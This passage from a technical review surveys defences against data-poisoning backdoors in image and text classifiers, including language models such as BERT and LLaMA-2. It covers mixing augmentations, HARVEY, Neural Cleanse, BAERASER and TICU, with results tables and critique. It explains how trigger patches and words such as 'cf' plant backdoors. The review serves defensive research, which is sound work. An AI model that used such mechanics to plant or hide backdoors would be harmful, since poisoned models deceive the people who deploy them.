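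## Augmentation during training, before unlearning begins

Augmenting the data during a network's initial training might keep a backdoor from forming, but flips and crops alone are not enough. In *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used flips and crops while training ResNet-18 networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and six of the seven attacks tested still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 94%. Augmentations that combine two images can work much better, though how much better depends heavily on the attack.

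### Mixup and CutMix

Mixup averages two training images, and averages their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2.$$

Each label is a list of ten numbers, with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. If a patched frog image labelled "aeroplane" is mixed with a clean dog image at $\lambda = 0.5$, the result is a double image with a half-strength patch and a label that is half "aeroplane" and half "dog".

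CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another:

$$\tilde x = M\odot x_1 + (1-M)\odot x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)y_2.$$

The mask $M$ is 0 inside a box and 1 everywhere else, so $x_2$ fills the box and $x_1$ fills the rest. On an image of width $w$ and height $h$, the box measures $w\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ by $h\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so its area is a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the image's area. The box is centred on a random point.

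With $\lambda = 0.75$ on a 32×32 image, the box is 16 pixels square and covers a quarter of the picture. Mixing the patched frog with the clean dog can then turn out in four ways:

| What the patched frog supplies | Patch in the mix? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The box, including the patch | Yes | 0.25 aeroplane, 0.75 dog |
| The box, without the patch | No | 0.25 aeroplane, 0.75 dog |
| The background, including the patch | Yes | 0.75 aeroplane, 0.25 dog |
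| The background, with the box over the patch | No | 0.75 aeroplane, 0.25 dog |

In the first row, the patch appears with a target-label weight of only 0.25, compared with 1 in the original poisoned sample. In the second and fourth rows, the label includes "aeroplane" even though the image has no patch. Over many mixes, the patch becomes a less reliable sign of the target label.

The third row is the main weakness when the patch is in the corner. If $\lambda$ and the centre of the box are both uniformly random, about one box in eight covers the whole 3×3 corner patch, while more than a third would cover one in the middle of the image. The patch therefore usually survives when the patched frog is the background.

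### Early results and later tests

Two related papers made the case for this defence: Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, and an extended version, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021), in *DP-InstaHide*. Their attack differs from the running example. They stamped a 4×4 patch on CIFAR-10 images that already belonged to the target class, at a random position each time, and left the labels alone. Then they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and counted how often it assigned patched images from one other class to the target class. The 2021 results, averaged over 20 runs, are in per cent:

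| Training | Accuracy (10% of class patched) | Attack success | Accuracy (whole class patched) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3 | 45.6 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| Mixup | 94.4 | 23.9 | 85.3 | 99.8 |
| CutMix | 95.1 | 7.0 | 94.2 | 14.1 |

The accuracy figures help to explain why mixup failed when the whole class carried the patch. The undefended network lost about nine points, roughly what it would lose by misclassifying nearly every clean image of the target class. If that class is aeroplanes, the network never saw an aeroplane without a patch, so it learned the patch and largely ignored the aeroplane. Mixup doesn't change this, because any mix containing a share $\lambda$ of an aeroplane also contains the patch at strength $\lambda$, so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix often produces a mix with a piece of wing and no patch. The network can get that label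 right only by recognising wings, and its accuracy recovers to 94.2%. When nine in ten aeroplanes are clean, mixup also produces aeroplane mixes without the patch, and it roughly halves the attack's success.

This mechanism mostly doesn't apply to the running example. The attacker there leaves the real aeroplane images untouched, so the network learns from them what an aeroplane looks like. A patch-free piece of a frog image labelled "aeroplane" is just a labelling error, and the patch remains the only feature that explains the poisoned labels.

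A later test supports this. Gao (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attack Via Prerequisite Transformation*, stamped a patch on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 5% of the training set, in two versions of the attack. With relabelled images, ASR was 95.7% without a defence, 90.6% with mixup and 83.9% with CutMix. When the images all came from the target class, ASR was 81.6%, 67.0% and 41.6%. CutMix worked much better in the second version, but still far less well than in *DP-InstaHide*, perhaps partly because Gao's patch was always in the bottom right corner. The experiment is rough, with short training and figures that vary by more than ten points depending on the epoch chosen. It is still the closest thing to a re-test on the running example, and CutMix leaves that backdoor largely working.

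The size of the effect varied even in the original work. With the whole class patched, the 2020 paper reported 36% attack success for CutMix over only four runs, while the 2021 paper reported 14.1%. CutMix beat mixup in both papers. It also beat mixup against two subtler backdoors in the 2021 paper, cutting attack success from 65% to 15% and from 60% to 10%. Mixup did better against Witches' Brew, which has no trigger, lowering attack success from 90% to 45%, while CutMix lowered it only to 75%. Averaging four images at a time lowered it to 5%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.08% to 87.45%.

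*DP-InstaHide* also proves that mixup combined with random noise satisfies differential privacy, which means that adding or removing one training sample changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. When the defender draws $T$ mixes of $k$ images each and adds noise of scale $\sigma$ (with the data scaled to unit diameter), $\epsilon \le T/(k\sigma)$. By an earlier theorem, this limits the effect of poisoning. If the attacker alters $l$ samples, the attacker's loss, a number that is high when the attack fails, stays at or above $e^{-l\epsilon}$ times its value on clean data. With 5,000 poisoned samples and even a very strict $\epsilon$ of 0.01, that factor is $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, so the bound gives effectively no protection. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge that the defence works better in practice than the theory guarantees, and they found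 the theory a good guide to results against Witches' Brew. It can't explain the patch results, though, because the proof covers mixup, which failed the hardest test, but not CutMix, which passed it.

Outside ordinary image classifiers, the evidence is thin and mixed. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) tested a variant of CutMix on networks that learn from unlabelled images, with 0.5% and 1% of the data poisoned. The variant alone lowered ASR sufficiently, and adding it to two methods that filter out poisoned samples improved both. *Active Poisoning* (2024) found that augmentation gave no significant protection to classifiers of brain signals. Those augmentations only added noise, rescaled the signal, shifted its frequency or weakened channels. The training set also still included the unaltered poisoned recordings, so the network could learn the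 trigger from them.

### When mixing carries the trigger along

CutMix can copy an intact trigger into a clean image, as in the first row of the four-way table. Zhu and colleagues raise this objection mainly against Attentive CutMix, which pastes the region that the network responds to most. In a backdoored network, this region is often the trigger.

The harm this does depends on the label. Labelling a patched dog 0.75 "dog" trains the network to treat patched dogs as mostly dogs, which works more against the backdoor than for it. The objection is stronger when the pasted box is large, and when a stealthy trigger covers the whole image so that any large piece contains some of it.

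AttentionMix, their alternative, blends the important region instead of pasting it:

1. For image $x_1$, add up the squared activations in the network's last feature maps. This gives an attention map, which AttentionMix enlarges to the size of the image and rescales to run from 0 to 1.
2. Mark every pixel with attention of at least 0.1. Call this region $R$.
3. Compute $w_1$, the share of $x_1$'s total attention that falls in $R$, and $w_2$, the share of $x_2$'s attention that falls in the same place.
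4. Outside $R$, keep $x_1$. Inside it, mix the two images with weights $w_1/(w_1+w_2)$ and $w_2/(w_1+w_2)$.
5. Give $x_2$'s label the weight $w_1 w_2/(w_1+w_2)$, and $x_1$'s label the rest.

AttentionMix is meant to spoil the trigger by blending images, but it does little to a small patch over unimportant background. Suppose the network's attention is split 90% to the white patch on the frog and 10% to the same corner of the clean dog image. The patch then stays at 90% strength, and the label is still 91% "aeroplane". If the trigger spreads across the image, the two shares are likely to be similar, and the blend is close to half and half.

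Zhu and colleagues use AttentionMix in a method that trains two networks. The first, the Victim, trains mainly on samples it already classifies with confidence, which are mostly poisoned early in training. The second, the Beneficiary, trains on the samples that the Victim classifies with low confidence. AttentionMix is meant to neutralise any poisoned samples among these. In a final stage, the Beneficiary relabels the suspicious samples and trains on them too.

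They also tested the full method with other augmentations in place of AttentionMix. Against BadNets, all four options left an ASR below 1%, though AttentionMix did slightly worse than the others. Against WaNet, AttentionMix left an ASR of 0.54%, compared with 13.88% for Attentive CutMix, 42.10% for mixup and 53.23% for CutMix. However, the mixup and CutMix figures for WaNet are identical to those for the input-aware attack, in both accuracy and ASR, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

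A second experiment is more useful for judging augmentation, because it adds AttentionMix to filtering and changes nothing else. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR on CIFAR-10, in per cent, without the final stage:

| Attack | No defence | Filtering only | Filtering and AttentionMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.36 / 100 | 93.50 / 10.01 | 92.27 / 0.42 |
| Blend | 94.57 / 99.76 | 93.47 / 76.70 | 92.72 / 1.42 |
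| WaNet | 94.21 / 95.84 | 92.92 / 90.97 | 91.58 / 25.16 |
| Input-aware | 94.66 / 95.18 | 93.80 / 93.04 | 93.08 / 50.01 |

Augmentation lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.4 points, a small loss relative to the drop in attack success rate (ASR). Against Blend, accuracy fell by three quarters of a point while ASR fell by 75 points. Filtering helped by removing many of the poisoned samples before augmentation. The two stealthiest attacks still worked a quarter to half of the time, and only the final stage, which includes relabelling, reduced their ASR to about 1%.

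### Finding the samples to unlearn

Augmentation also affects whether the defender can find a forget set. ABL relies on the network fitting poisoned samples faster than clean ones, and augmentation could narrow or widen that gap. A random crop may remove a trigger patch in the corner, leaving a mislabeled image that is hard to fit, so its loss stays high and it looks clean. But clean images also become harder to fit when they look different in every epoch. If the trigger survives every alteration, the poisoned samples stay easy to fit and the gap widens.

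Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) turned augmentation off while isolating samples, as Li and colleagues did, to stabilise the learning of the backdoor. Neither paper reports what happens when augmentation is left on.

In Gao's runs with relabelled images, ASR was low for roughly the first four epochs of training with mixup or CutMix and high after that, which suggests that mixing delays the backdoor. Gao doesn't show a matching curve for ordinary training, so the length of the delay is unknown. A delay of a few epochs should matter little to ABL, because when Li and colleagues isolated the suspected examples after 10, 20, 30 and 40 epochs, the final ASR for BadNets ranged only from 1.12% to 4.05%. The delay could disrupt the Victim network more, because it starts filtering after a single epoch.

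Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, takes the opposite approach to weakening the backdoor. It deliberately trains a network to be as backdoored as possible, and uses that network as a detector:

1. Train a network normally for 20 epochs. Treat the half of the samples with the lowest loss as suspects and the other half as probably clean.
2. Start a new network, the reference model. Train it on the suspects for ten epochs, with a loss barrier like ABL's. Then run one epoch of gradient ascent on the probably *clean* samples, so that the network forgets how to recognise ordinary images.
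3. Use the reference model to divide the whole dataset again. Take the more suspicious half of the new suspects as training data for the next round, and repeat for 20 rounds.
4. By now the reference model is so biased that clean images of the target class look suspicious as well. Recheck the suspects with the reference model from the first round, which still knows something about ordinary images, and return the ones it considers clean.
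5. Discard the remaining suspects and train a fresh network on everything else, this time with augmentation.

Here the defender applies unlearning to the clean data, in a network that they will later discard. Without the ascent step, the final network's accuracy was 5 to 13 points lower across four attacks, because the detector flagged too many clean images.

HARVEY divides the data by a loss called reverse cross-entropy, which for a single label is $C(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label and $C$ is a constant. The threshold is $C/2$, or $p = 50\%$. Zhao and Wressnegger report that ordinary cross-entropy did worse against BadNets, with 89.85% accuracy compared with HARVEY's 93.34%. But their comparison used a cross-entropy threshold of 5.0, which accepts a sample as clean only if $p$ is below 0.7%. Both losses fall as $p$ rises, so they rank the samples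 in the same order, and a cross-entropy threshold of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ would divide them exactly as HARVEY's does. The advantage of the reverse loss is that its midpoint is an obvious threshold.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, HARVEY found between 98.5% and 100% of the poisoned samples for six attacks. The final networks had attack success rates (ASRs) from 0.49% to 1.22%, and their clean accuracy was within about a percentage point of the undefended networks'. In the same tests, ABL left an ASR of 55.81% against WaNet and lost almost 15 points of accuracy against a clean-label attack. HARVEY does discard many clean images. For BadNets, only 56% of the images it rejected were poisoned, so about 4,000 clean images were lost. Retraining works after HARVEY's filtering, unlike after ABL's isolation, because almost no poisoned samples remain.

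Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a similar method in *Mellivora Capensis*. They make the network unlearn a small set of probably clean samples, retrain it on the rest, and treat whatever it then misclassifies as clean. To choose the first clean samples, they perturb images and select those whose predictions are unstable, because they found that poisoned samples withstand perturbation better than clean ones. An earlier defence, D-ST, instead relies on poisoned samples being more sensitive to transformations. Both can be true, because a slight change to every pixel leaves the white patch visible in its corner, while a rotation moves it.

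A defender can also use augmentation to detect poisoned samples, but the method is unreliable. When Zhao and Wressnegger ran D-ST on ResNet-18, it caught 99.98% of the BadNets samples but only 23.62% of the WaNet samples. On a smaller network, it caught 7.28% of the BadNets samples.

An augmentation strong enough to keep a network from learning the trigger may also hide the samples that carry it. For a defender who wants both augmentation and detection, the sensible order is to leave augmentation off while looking for poisoned samples, then turn it on when training the network that will be used. Using a separate network for detection avoids the conflict but takes longer. HARVEY took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

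### Augmenting the forget set

Once the defender has a forget set, augmentation could enlarge it, for example by turning 500 patched images into thousands of cropped, flipped or recoloured ones. In *Data Augmentation Improves Machine Unlearning*, Falcao and Cordeiro (2025) provide the most direct evidence that augmentation helps unlearning, though they studied the removal of ordinary data rather than backdoors. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under seven augmentation settings, then used three unlearning methods to make each network forget a random 10% or 50% of its training images. Their main score averages the gap between the unlearned network and a retrained one on four measures, including accuracy and resistance to attacks that guess whether an image was in the training set.

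On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment, which applies a simple random alteration to each image, improved this score for the method SalUn by 40.12% when it forgot 10% of the data and by 18.61% when it forgot half. But the paper's title is too general, because the paper's figures imply that TrivialAugment made SalUn worse on CIFAR-10 with 10% forgotten, widening its average gap from about 1.2 to 2.2 points. The gap for a method that assigns random labels doubled, from about 1.8 to 3.6. Only plain fine-tuning improved, from 3.4 to 2.2.

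Falcao and Cordeiro used the same augmentation for the original training, the unlearning and the retrained network used for comparison, so it is also unclear which stage produced any benefit. A better score may mean only that the original network had memorised less.

Augmentation during training can make it unclear what a model needs to forget. *Privacy-Preserving Debiasing using Data Augmentation and Machine Unlearning* (2024) warns, in the context of privacy and bias, that augmentation and unlearning are not independent. For example, over 100 epochs of training with CutMix, pieces of one poisoned frog image end up in many other images under many different labels, and a forget set of original images contains none of those mixes.

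The closest experiment in backdoor research is a side test by Li and colleagues, who added random noise to the isolated images and trained on them normally, without gradient ascent. With 1% of the data isolated, the attack success rate for BadNets stayed at 100%. With 20% isolated, it fell to 57.54%, whereas relabeling the isolated images with a network trained on the remaining data lowered it to 21.26%.

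Augmentation can help with that relabelling. In *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, Pal, Wang and colleagues had a backdoored network relabel its own training data, and it repeated the attacker's label wherever the trigger appeared. They then tried about thirty alterations on triggered test images from three attacks. No single alteration worked against all three, but cropping to half of the image and flipping it upside down lowered ASR considerably, so they applied this to the images before the network labelled them. Zhu and colleagues similarly average the predictions over several crops and flips when they relabel suspicious samples.

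No controlled study appears to have tested gradient ascent on a backdoor with and without an augmented forget set. The outcome would probably depend on how the attacker labelled the poisoned images. If a crop removes the trigger patch from a frog labelled "aeroplane", ascent makes the network less likely to classify an ordinary frog as an aeroplane, which does no harm. In a clean-label attack, where poisoned images keep their correct labels, the same crop leaves an ordinary aeroplane labelled "aeroplane", and ascent trains the network to stop recognising aeroplanes.

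## Adding the trigger to clean examples with correct labels

Gradient ascent makes "aeroplane" less likely on a patched frog, but it doesn't favour "frog" over any other class. A defender who has the trigger can instead stamp the white patch on copies of clean images, keep the true labels and fine-tune the network until the patch stops affecting its predictions. This is the most direct way to combine augmentation with unlearning, because training on the altered copies is what removes the backdoor.

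If $S$ is the set of clean images chosen for stamping and $T$ is the trigger function, the objective is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y) \;+\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(T(x)),y).$$

Two things differ from the ascent objective: the minus sign has become a plus, and the true label $y$ has replaced the attacker's label $y^*$. The loss can't fall below zero, so training has a natural end. The trigger is also much less likely to shift. Each step of size $s$ raises the true class's logit by $s(1-p_c)$ and lowers every other logit by $s\,p_k$. For the three-class frog whose trigger shifted to "truck" under ascent, the same starting point and step size now give:

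| Steps | Aeroplane (target) | Truck (wrong) | Frog (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.717 | 0.128 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.137 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.238 | 0.102 | 0.659 |

"Frog" has the highest probability after two steps, whereas under ascent its probability never rose above about 10%. The steps are largest when the network is most wrong and shrink as it improves, the reverse of ascent. Real networks will follow this path only loosely because all images share the same weights.

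### Neural Cleanse

The defender rarely has the real trigger, so *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs a small patch that has the same effect. The defender then takes a clean sample equal to 10% of the training data, adds the patch to a fifth of it without changing the labels, and fine-tunes the network on the whole sample for one epoch.

Wang and colleagues also ran two variants on the same clean sample, one with the attacker's original trigger and one with no trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, in per cent.

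| Network | Before | Clean images only | Recovered trigger | Original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.54 / 99.90 | 97.38 / 93.37 | 97.69 / 0.57 | 97.77 / 0.29 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 96.51 / 97.40 | 92.02 / 95.69 | 92.91 / 0.14 | 90.06 / 0.19 |
| YouTube Face | 97.50 / 97.20 | 97.80 / 95.10 | 97.90 / 6.70 | 97.90 / 0.00 |
| PubFig (faces) | 95.69 / 97.03 | 97.69 / 93.30 | 97.38 / 6.09 | 97.38 / 1.41 |
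| Trojan Square (faces) | 70.80 / 99.90 | 79.50 / 10.91 | 79.20 / 3.70 | 79.60 / 0.00 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 71.40 / 97.60 | 79.50 / 0.00 | 78.80 / 0.00 | 79.60 / 0.00 |

The first four networks learned their backdoors from poisoned data, as in the running example. Fine-tuning them on clean images barely weakened the backdoor, while stamping the recovered trigger on a fifth of the images cut ASR to 6.70% or less. For all four, clean accuracy was within a point of what fine-tuning on clean images alone gave. The traffic-sign network lost 3.6 points with stamping and 4.5 without it, so the fine-tuning itself probably caused the loss. This is one of the best-controlled tests of augmentation on this subject, but it only measures what stamping adds to fine-tuning and doesn't test ascent.

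In the two Trojan networks, the attacker had retuned specific neurons. Training on clean images alone removed these backdoors completely or almost completely, so stamping the trigger onto the images could improve the result only slightly.

Stamping also worked when the recovered trigger was inaccurate. On Trojan Square, the recovered trigger activated rather different neurons from the original. When Wang and colleagues used it to choose which neurons to prune, removing 30% of neurons cut the recovered trigger's ASR to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Stamping the recovered trigger on training images reduced the original trigger's ASR to 3.70%.

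### When one recovered trigger isn't enough

That tolerance has limits. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with 51 different black-and-white 3×3 patches, always with class 0 as the target. It then reconstructed a patch from each network ten times, using a search modelled on Neural Cleanse. The results varied a lot from run to run, and many recovered patches worked better than the attacker's own. One network trained on a checkerboard patch also responded to the inverted checkerboard. Unlearning with a single recovered patch left the original trigger with an ASR between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the run.

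Their remedy is to recover a whole range of patches. A small generator network $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a patch, and training minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; \beta - F(G(z))\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\hat I(G(z);z').$$

$F$ is the average probability of the target label when images carry the patch. The first term becomes zero once the patches reach the required strength $\beta$. $\hat I$ estimates how varied the patches are, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to variety. The defender then samples patches from the generator, stamps them on clean images, and keeps the true labels.

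After the repair with $\beta = 0.9$, the original triggers had an average ASR of 3.4% and a worst-case ASR of 5.9%. Stamping the original trigger instead of a recovered one reduced the average only to 2.4%, so more accurate recovery would have helped little. Qiao and colleagues chose 0.9 by comparing results on the original triggers, which a real defender couldn't do, but ASR stayed below 9.1% for every $\beta$ they tried. They observed no loss of clean accuracy. However, their defender had 8,000 clean images and knew the size of the patch.

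### Ascent on the same recovered triggers

A recovered trigger can just as well supply a forget set for ascent. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning*, took over the generator from Qiao and colleagues but changed the repair. Their method, BAERASER, minimises

$$\alpha\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x_c),y_c) - \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x_b),y_b)\big] + \beta\sum_k \omega_k\,|\theta_k-\theta_{0,k}|,$$

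where $x_c$ is a clean image and $x_b$ is an image with a recovered trigger and the target label $y_b$. ($\alpha$ and $\beta$ have nothing to do with the generator's settings here.) The last term penalises each weight for moving away from its starting value $\theta_{0,k}$. The penalty $\omega_k$ is larger for weights to which the loss on clean images is more sensitive.

Liu and colleagues compared BAERASER with the stamping repair from Qiao and colleagues, which directly tests gradient ascent against training on correctly labelled copies. These are the results for 3×3 triggers on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy first and then ASR, in per cent. The average also includes two larger trigger sizes.

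| Attack | Before | Stamping with true labels | BAERASER (ascent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.81 / 98.80 | 78.95 / 9.52 | 79.31 / 7.96 |
| TrojanNN | 84.15 / 99.74 | 65.73 / 58.21 | 71.05 / 8.65 |
| IMC | 84.30 / 99.98 | 68.31 / 63.67 | 71.92 / 12.55 |
| Average of nine settings | 83.92 / 99.26 | 71.07 / 45.49 | 74.71 / 8.18 |

The two repairs performed similarly against BadNets. Ascent was far better on both measures against TrojanNN (the Trojan attack from the Neural Cleanse experiments) and IMC (which combines a backdoor with adversarial perturbations). By the usual definition, ascent was more precise.

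I would be cautious about this result because very few images may have been stamped with the trigger.

Qiao and colleagues stamp 1% of the images, and Liu and colleagues report using each method's recommended settings. At that rate, a sample of 5% of the data (2,500 images) includes about 25 stamped images per epoch. Neural Cleanse stamps a fifth of its sample, and BAERASER's objective weights triggered and clean images equally. A higher stamping rate might have closed some of the gap.

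The TrojanNN result is also surprising because in Neural Cleanse, clean images alone almost removed the same kind of backdoor, although the networks and datasets were different. Both repairs noticeably reduced clean accuracy here. BAERASER lost 9.2 points on average, though the paper's introduction puts the losses below 5%. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered images, so in some of the ascent results the trigger may now cause a different wrong label.

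### Triggers in text

Recovering a trigger from a text classifier is harder because the defender can't adjust words a little at a time, as they can pixels. In *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022) start with a weighted blend of the whole vocabulary at each position in the trigger. They gradually sharpen the weights until one word dominates, and back up if the search gets stuck. Gradient ascent on the recovered triggers cut ASR from 98.7% to 5.8%. Shen and colleagues describe this step as the standard unlearning from Neural Cleanse, but Neural Cleanse fine-tuned on correct labels. In this literature, "unlearning" can mean either gradient ascent or fine-tuning on correct labels.

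Sometimes the defender can guess the trigger without searching for it. In *I Know Your Triggers* (2022), Gao, Stokes and colleagues observed that the less conspicuous text triggers, such as unusual sentence structures and rare synonyms, come from small, publicly documented sets. Their method, Benign Backdoor Augmentation, applies those patterns to trusted texts and keeps the true labels. It aims to prevent a backdoor rather than remove one, since the network trains on these texts before it encounters any poisoned data.

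In one experiment, the language model BERT was first fine-tuned on trusted film reviews and on copies of them rewritten in the attacker's sentence structure. Before any poisoning, the network misclassified 14.90% of rewritten negative reviews as positive, because rewriting makes reviews harder to classify. Training then continued on new, partly poisoned reviews. The attack success rate (ASR) rose to 91.30% when this later training left out the trusted reviews and their rewritten copies, but only to 33.54% when it included them. Accuracy on rewritten reviews was 51.43% without them and 79.71% with them.

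A simple count explains why the stamped copies have to stay. Suppose the training data contains $n_p$ poisoned texts from some class and $n_s$ stamped texts from the same class with true labels. If the network can't tell the two groups apart, it minimises its loss by giving the target label a probability of

$$\frac{n_p}{n_p+n_s}.$$

The model learns to give triggered texts their true label only if the stamped texts outnumber the poisoned ones. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues found that ASR fluctuated from epoch to epoch when the two proportions were equal. In the running example, a defender who kept training on all 50,000 images would need more than 5,000 correctly labelled patched images from the nine non-target classes. Neural Cleanse needs far fewer because its fine-tuning data contains no poisoned examples.

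Guessing the trigger fails when it is a secret word. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their augmentation doesn't reduce the success of such attacks and suggest adding a filter that removes out-of-place words.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, hand the search to a large language model:

1. Train a classifier on the poisoned data and record how its confidence in each text changes early on. Take the 5% of texts with the largest variation. Their most common label is the likely target.
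2. Show the language model texts with that label and ask it for suspicious patterns.
3. Have it insert a candidate pattern into texts with other labels, report the classifier's losses back to it and let it revise the pattern. In one example it found the trigger "cf" within three rounds.
4. Insert the pattern into a copy of the whole dataset, keep the recorded labels and retrain on both versions.

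Across three datasets and four attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 93.29% to 14.29%, and average clean accuracy fell from 91.86% to 88.62%. The best competing method left an ASR of 27.98% with 87.15% accuracy. In one case, film reviews with a syntactic trigger, clean accuracy fell much further, from 90.55% to 70.26%.

Step 4 has a weakness that may explain some of the remaining ASR. The defender doesn't know which texts are poisoned, so the recorded labels include the attacker's. Twenty of every 100 texts are poisoned. After copying, 120 texts contain the trigger, and only the 80 copies of clean texts have true labels.

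The same idea works on models that generate text, with the original continuation in place of the true label. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, inserted a known trigger into 1% of ordinary web texts and trained the model to continue the text as if the trigger weren't there. Twenty training steps suppressed the targeted backdoor. Training on similar texts without the trigger left the backdoors intact, just as training on clean images did in Neural Cleanse.

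### How TICU works

The most developed version of this approach is Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), from Chapagain and colleagues. Simply stamping the trigger onto clean examples trains the network to give the right label when the trigger is present, whereas TICU trains it to give the same answer with and without the trigger.

TICU begins with a detector called CUBE, which groups the training texts by the network's internal representation of them. Poisoned texts share a trigger and tend to form small, tight clusters. TICU estimates a trigger distribution $P_{\mathcal T}$ from the texts in those clusters. For word and phrase triggers, this consists of words or short phrases that are unusually common in those texts, and for a syntactic trigger, it is the recovered sentence template.

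For each clean text $x$, TICU draws a trigger from $P_{\mathcal T}$ and adds it to make a triggered copy $x^t$. "A cinematic disaster" becomes "A cinematic disaster cf". Training then minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y) + \mathcal L_{\text{pred}} + 0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} + 0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_b\|_2^2.$$

The first term is ordinary training on the clean text. The second compares the two predictions:

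$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x^t)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x^t)\,\|\,f_\theta(x)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/q_k)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only if the two distributions are identical. If the network gives "negative" 95% probability on the clean review and 2% on the triggered copy, $\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}$ is about 6.4. If the second figure rises to 93%, it falls to about 0.007. A trigger that shifted to some third class would raise this loss as well, because any difference between the predictions counts.

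The third term, $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = 1-\cos\big(h_\theta(x),h_\theta(x^t)\big)$, does the same for the network's internal representations $h_\theta$. The last term keeps the weights near those of the backdoored network, $\theta_b$. Chapagain and colleagues set the coefficients of the three added terms to 1, 0.1 and 0.05 in every experiment.

TICU uses the true label only with the clean review, so if the network misclassifies that review, TICU trains it to make the same mistake on the triggered copy.

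### What the Pinsker bound guarantees

Chapagain and colleagues support the design with Pinsker's inequality. If $p$ and $q$ are the predictions with and without the trigger and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon$, then

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\epsilon/2}.$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any class or group of classes. A divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change to ten percentage points. With two classes, a review classified as negative with 95% confidence can't change to positive, but one classified with 55% confidence can.

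The bound applies to one pair at a time, but training lowers the average over all pairs. Moving a two-class prediction from 95% to the tipping point of 50% takes a divergence of about 0.49, so an average of 0.02 could mean that 4% of the pairs reached that point while the rest didn't change. A low average on the training texts also doesn't ensure a low average on new texts. Chapagain and colleagues point out that the bound covers only the triggers available in training and doesn't guarantee deletion. A faulty detector could leave the real trigger out of $P_{\mathcal T}$. They didn't measure how accurate CUBE was or test TICU with the true triggers, so it's impossible to tell failures of detection from failures of repair.

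### How well TICU works

The experiments cover five language models (BERT, DistilBERT, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2), three datasets and three attacks, giving 45 settings. The datasets are SST-2 (positive and negative film reviews), HSOL (social media posts labelled for hate speech) and AG News (news items on four topics). The attacks use rare words, a fixed phrase and a sentence structure as their triggers. In each setting, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training texts outside the target class.

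The strongest competing method in most settings was Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA), from Zhao, Xie and colleagues' *Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026). In the other settings, it was negative preference optimization (NPO). RGA weakens the gradient ascent as unlearning proceeds and penalises drift in the weights.

Chapagain and colleagues mainly judge a method by the gap between its triggered accuracy and that of a network retrained on clean data. TICU had the smaller gap in 30 of the 45 settings. These are some of its best and worst results, in per cent. ASR is what they call the label flip rate.

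| Setting | Triggered accuracy, retrained | Triggered accuracy, TICU | Triggered accuracy, rival | ASR, TICU | ASR, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, SST-2, syntactic | 78.99 | 79.35 | 66.89 | 19.96 | 5.96 |
| Qwen2, SST-2, phrase | 94.01 | 93.74 | 91.39 | 6.36 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2, HSOL, syntactic | 74.00 | 70.95 | 74.02 | 56.96 | 46.93 |
| Mistral, AG News, syntactic | 78.50 | 46.80 | 45.92 | 69.07 | 68.55 |
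| DistilBERT, HSOL, phrase | 94.26 | 95.29 | 94.68 | 60.30 | 7.48 |

The first row is the most striking, with a gap of 0.36 points for TICU and 12.10 for NPO. But NPO's gap had a standard deviation of 14.02 over three runs, so one bad run may account for much of it. In 21 of TICU's 30 wins, the margin was under one point.

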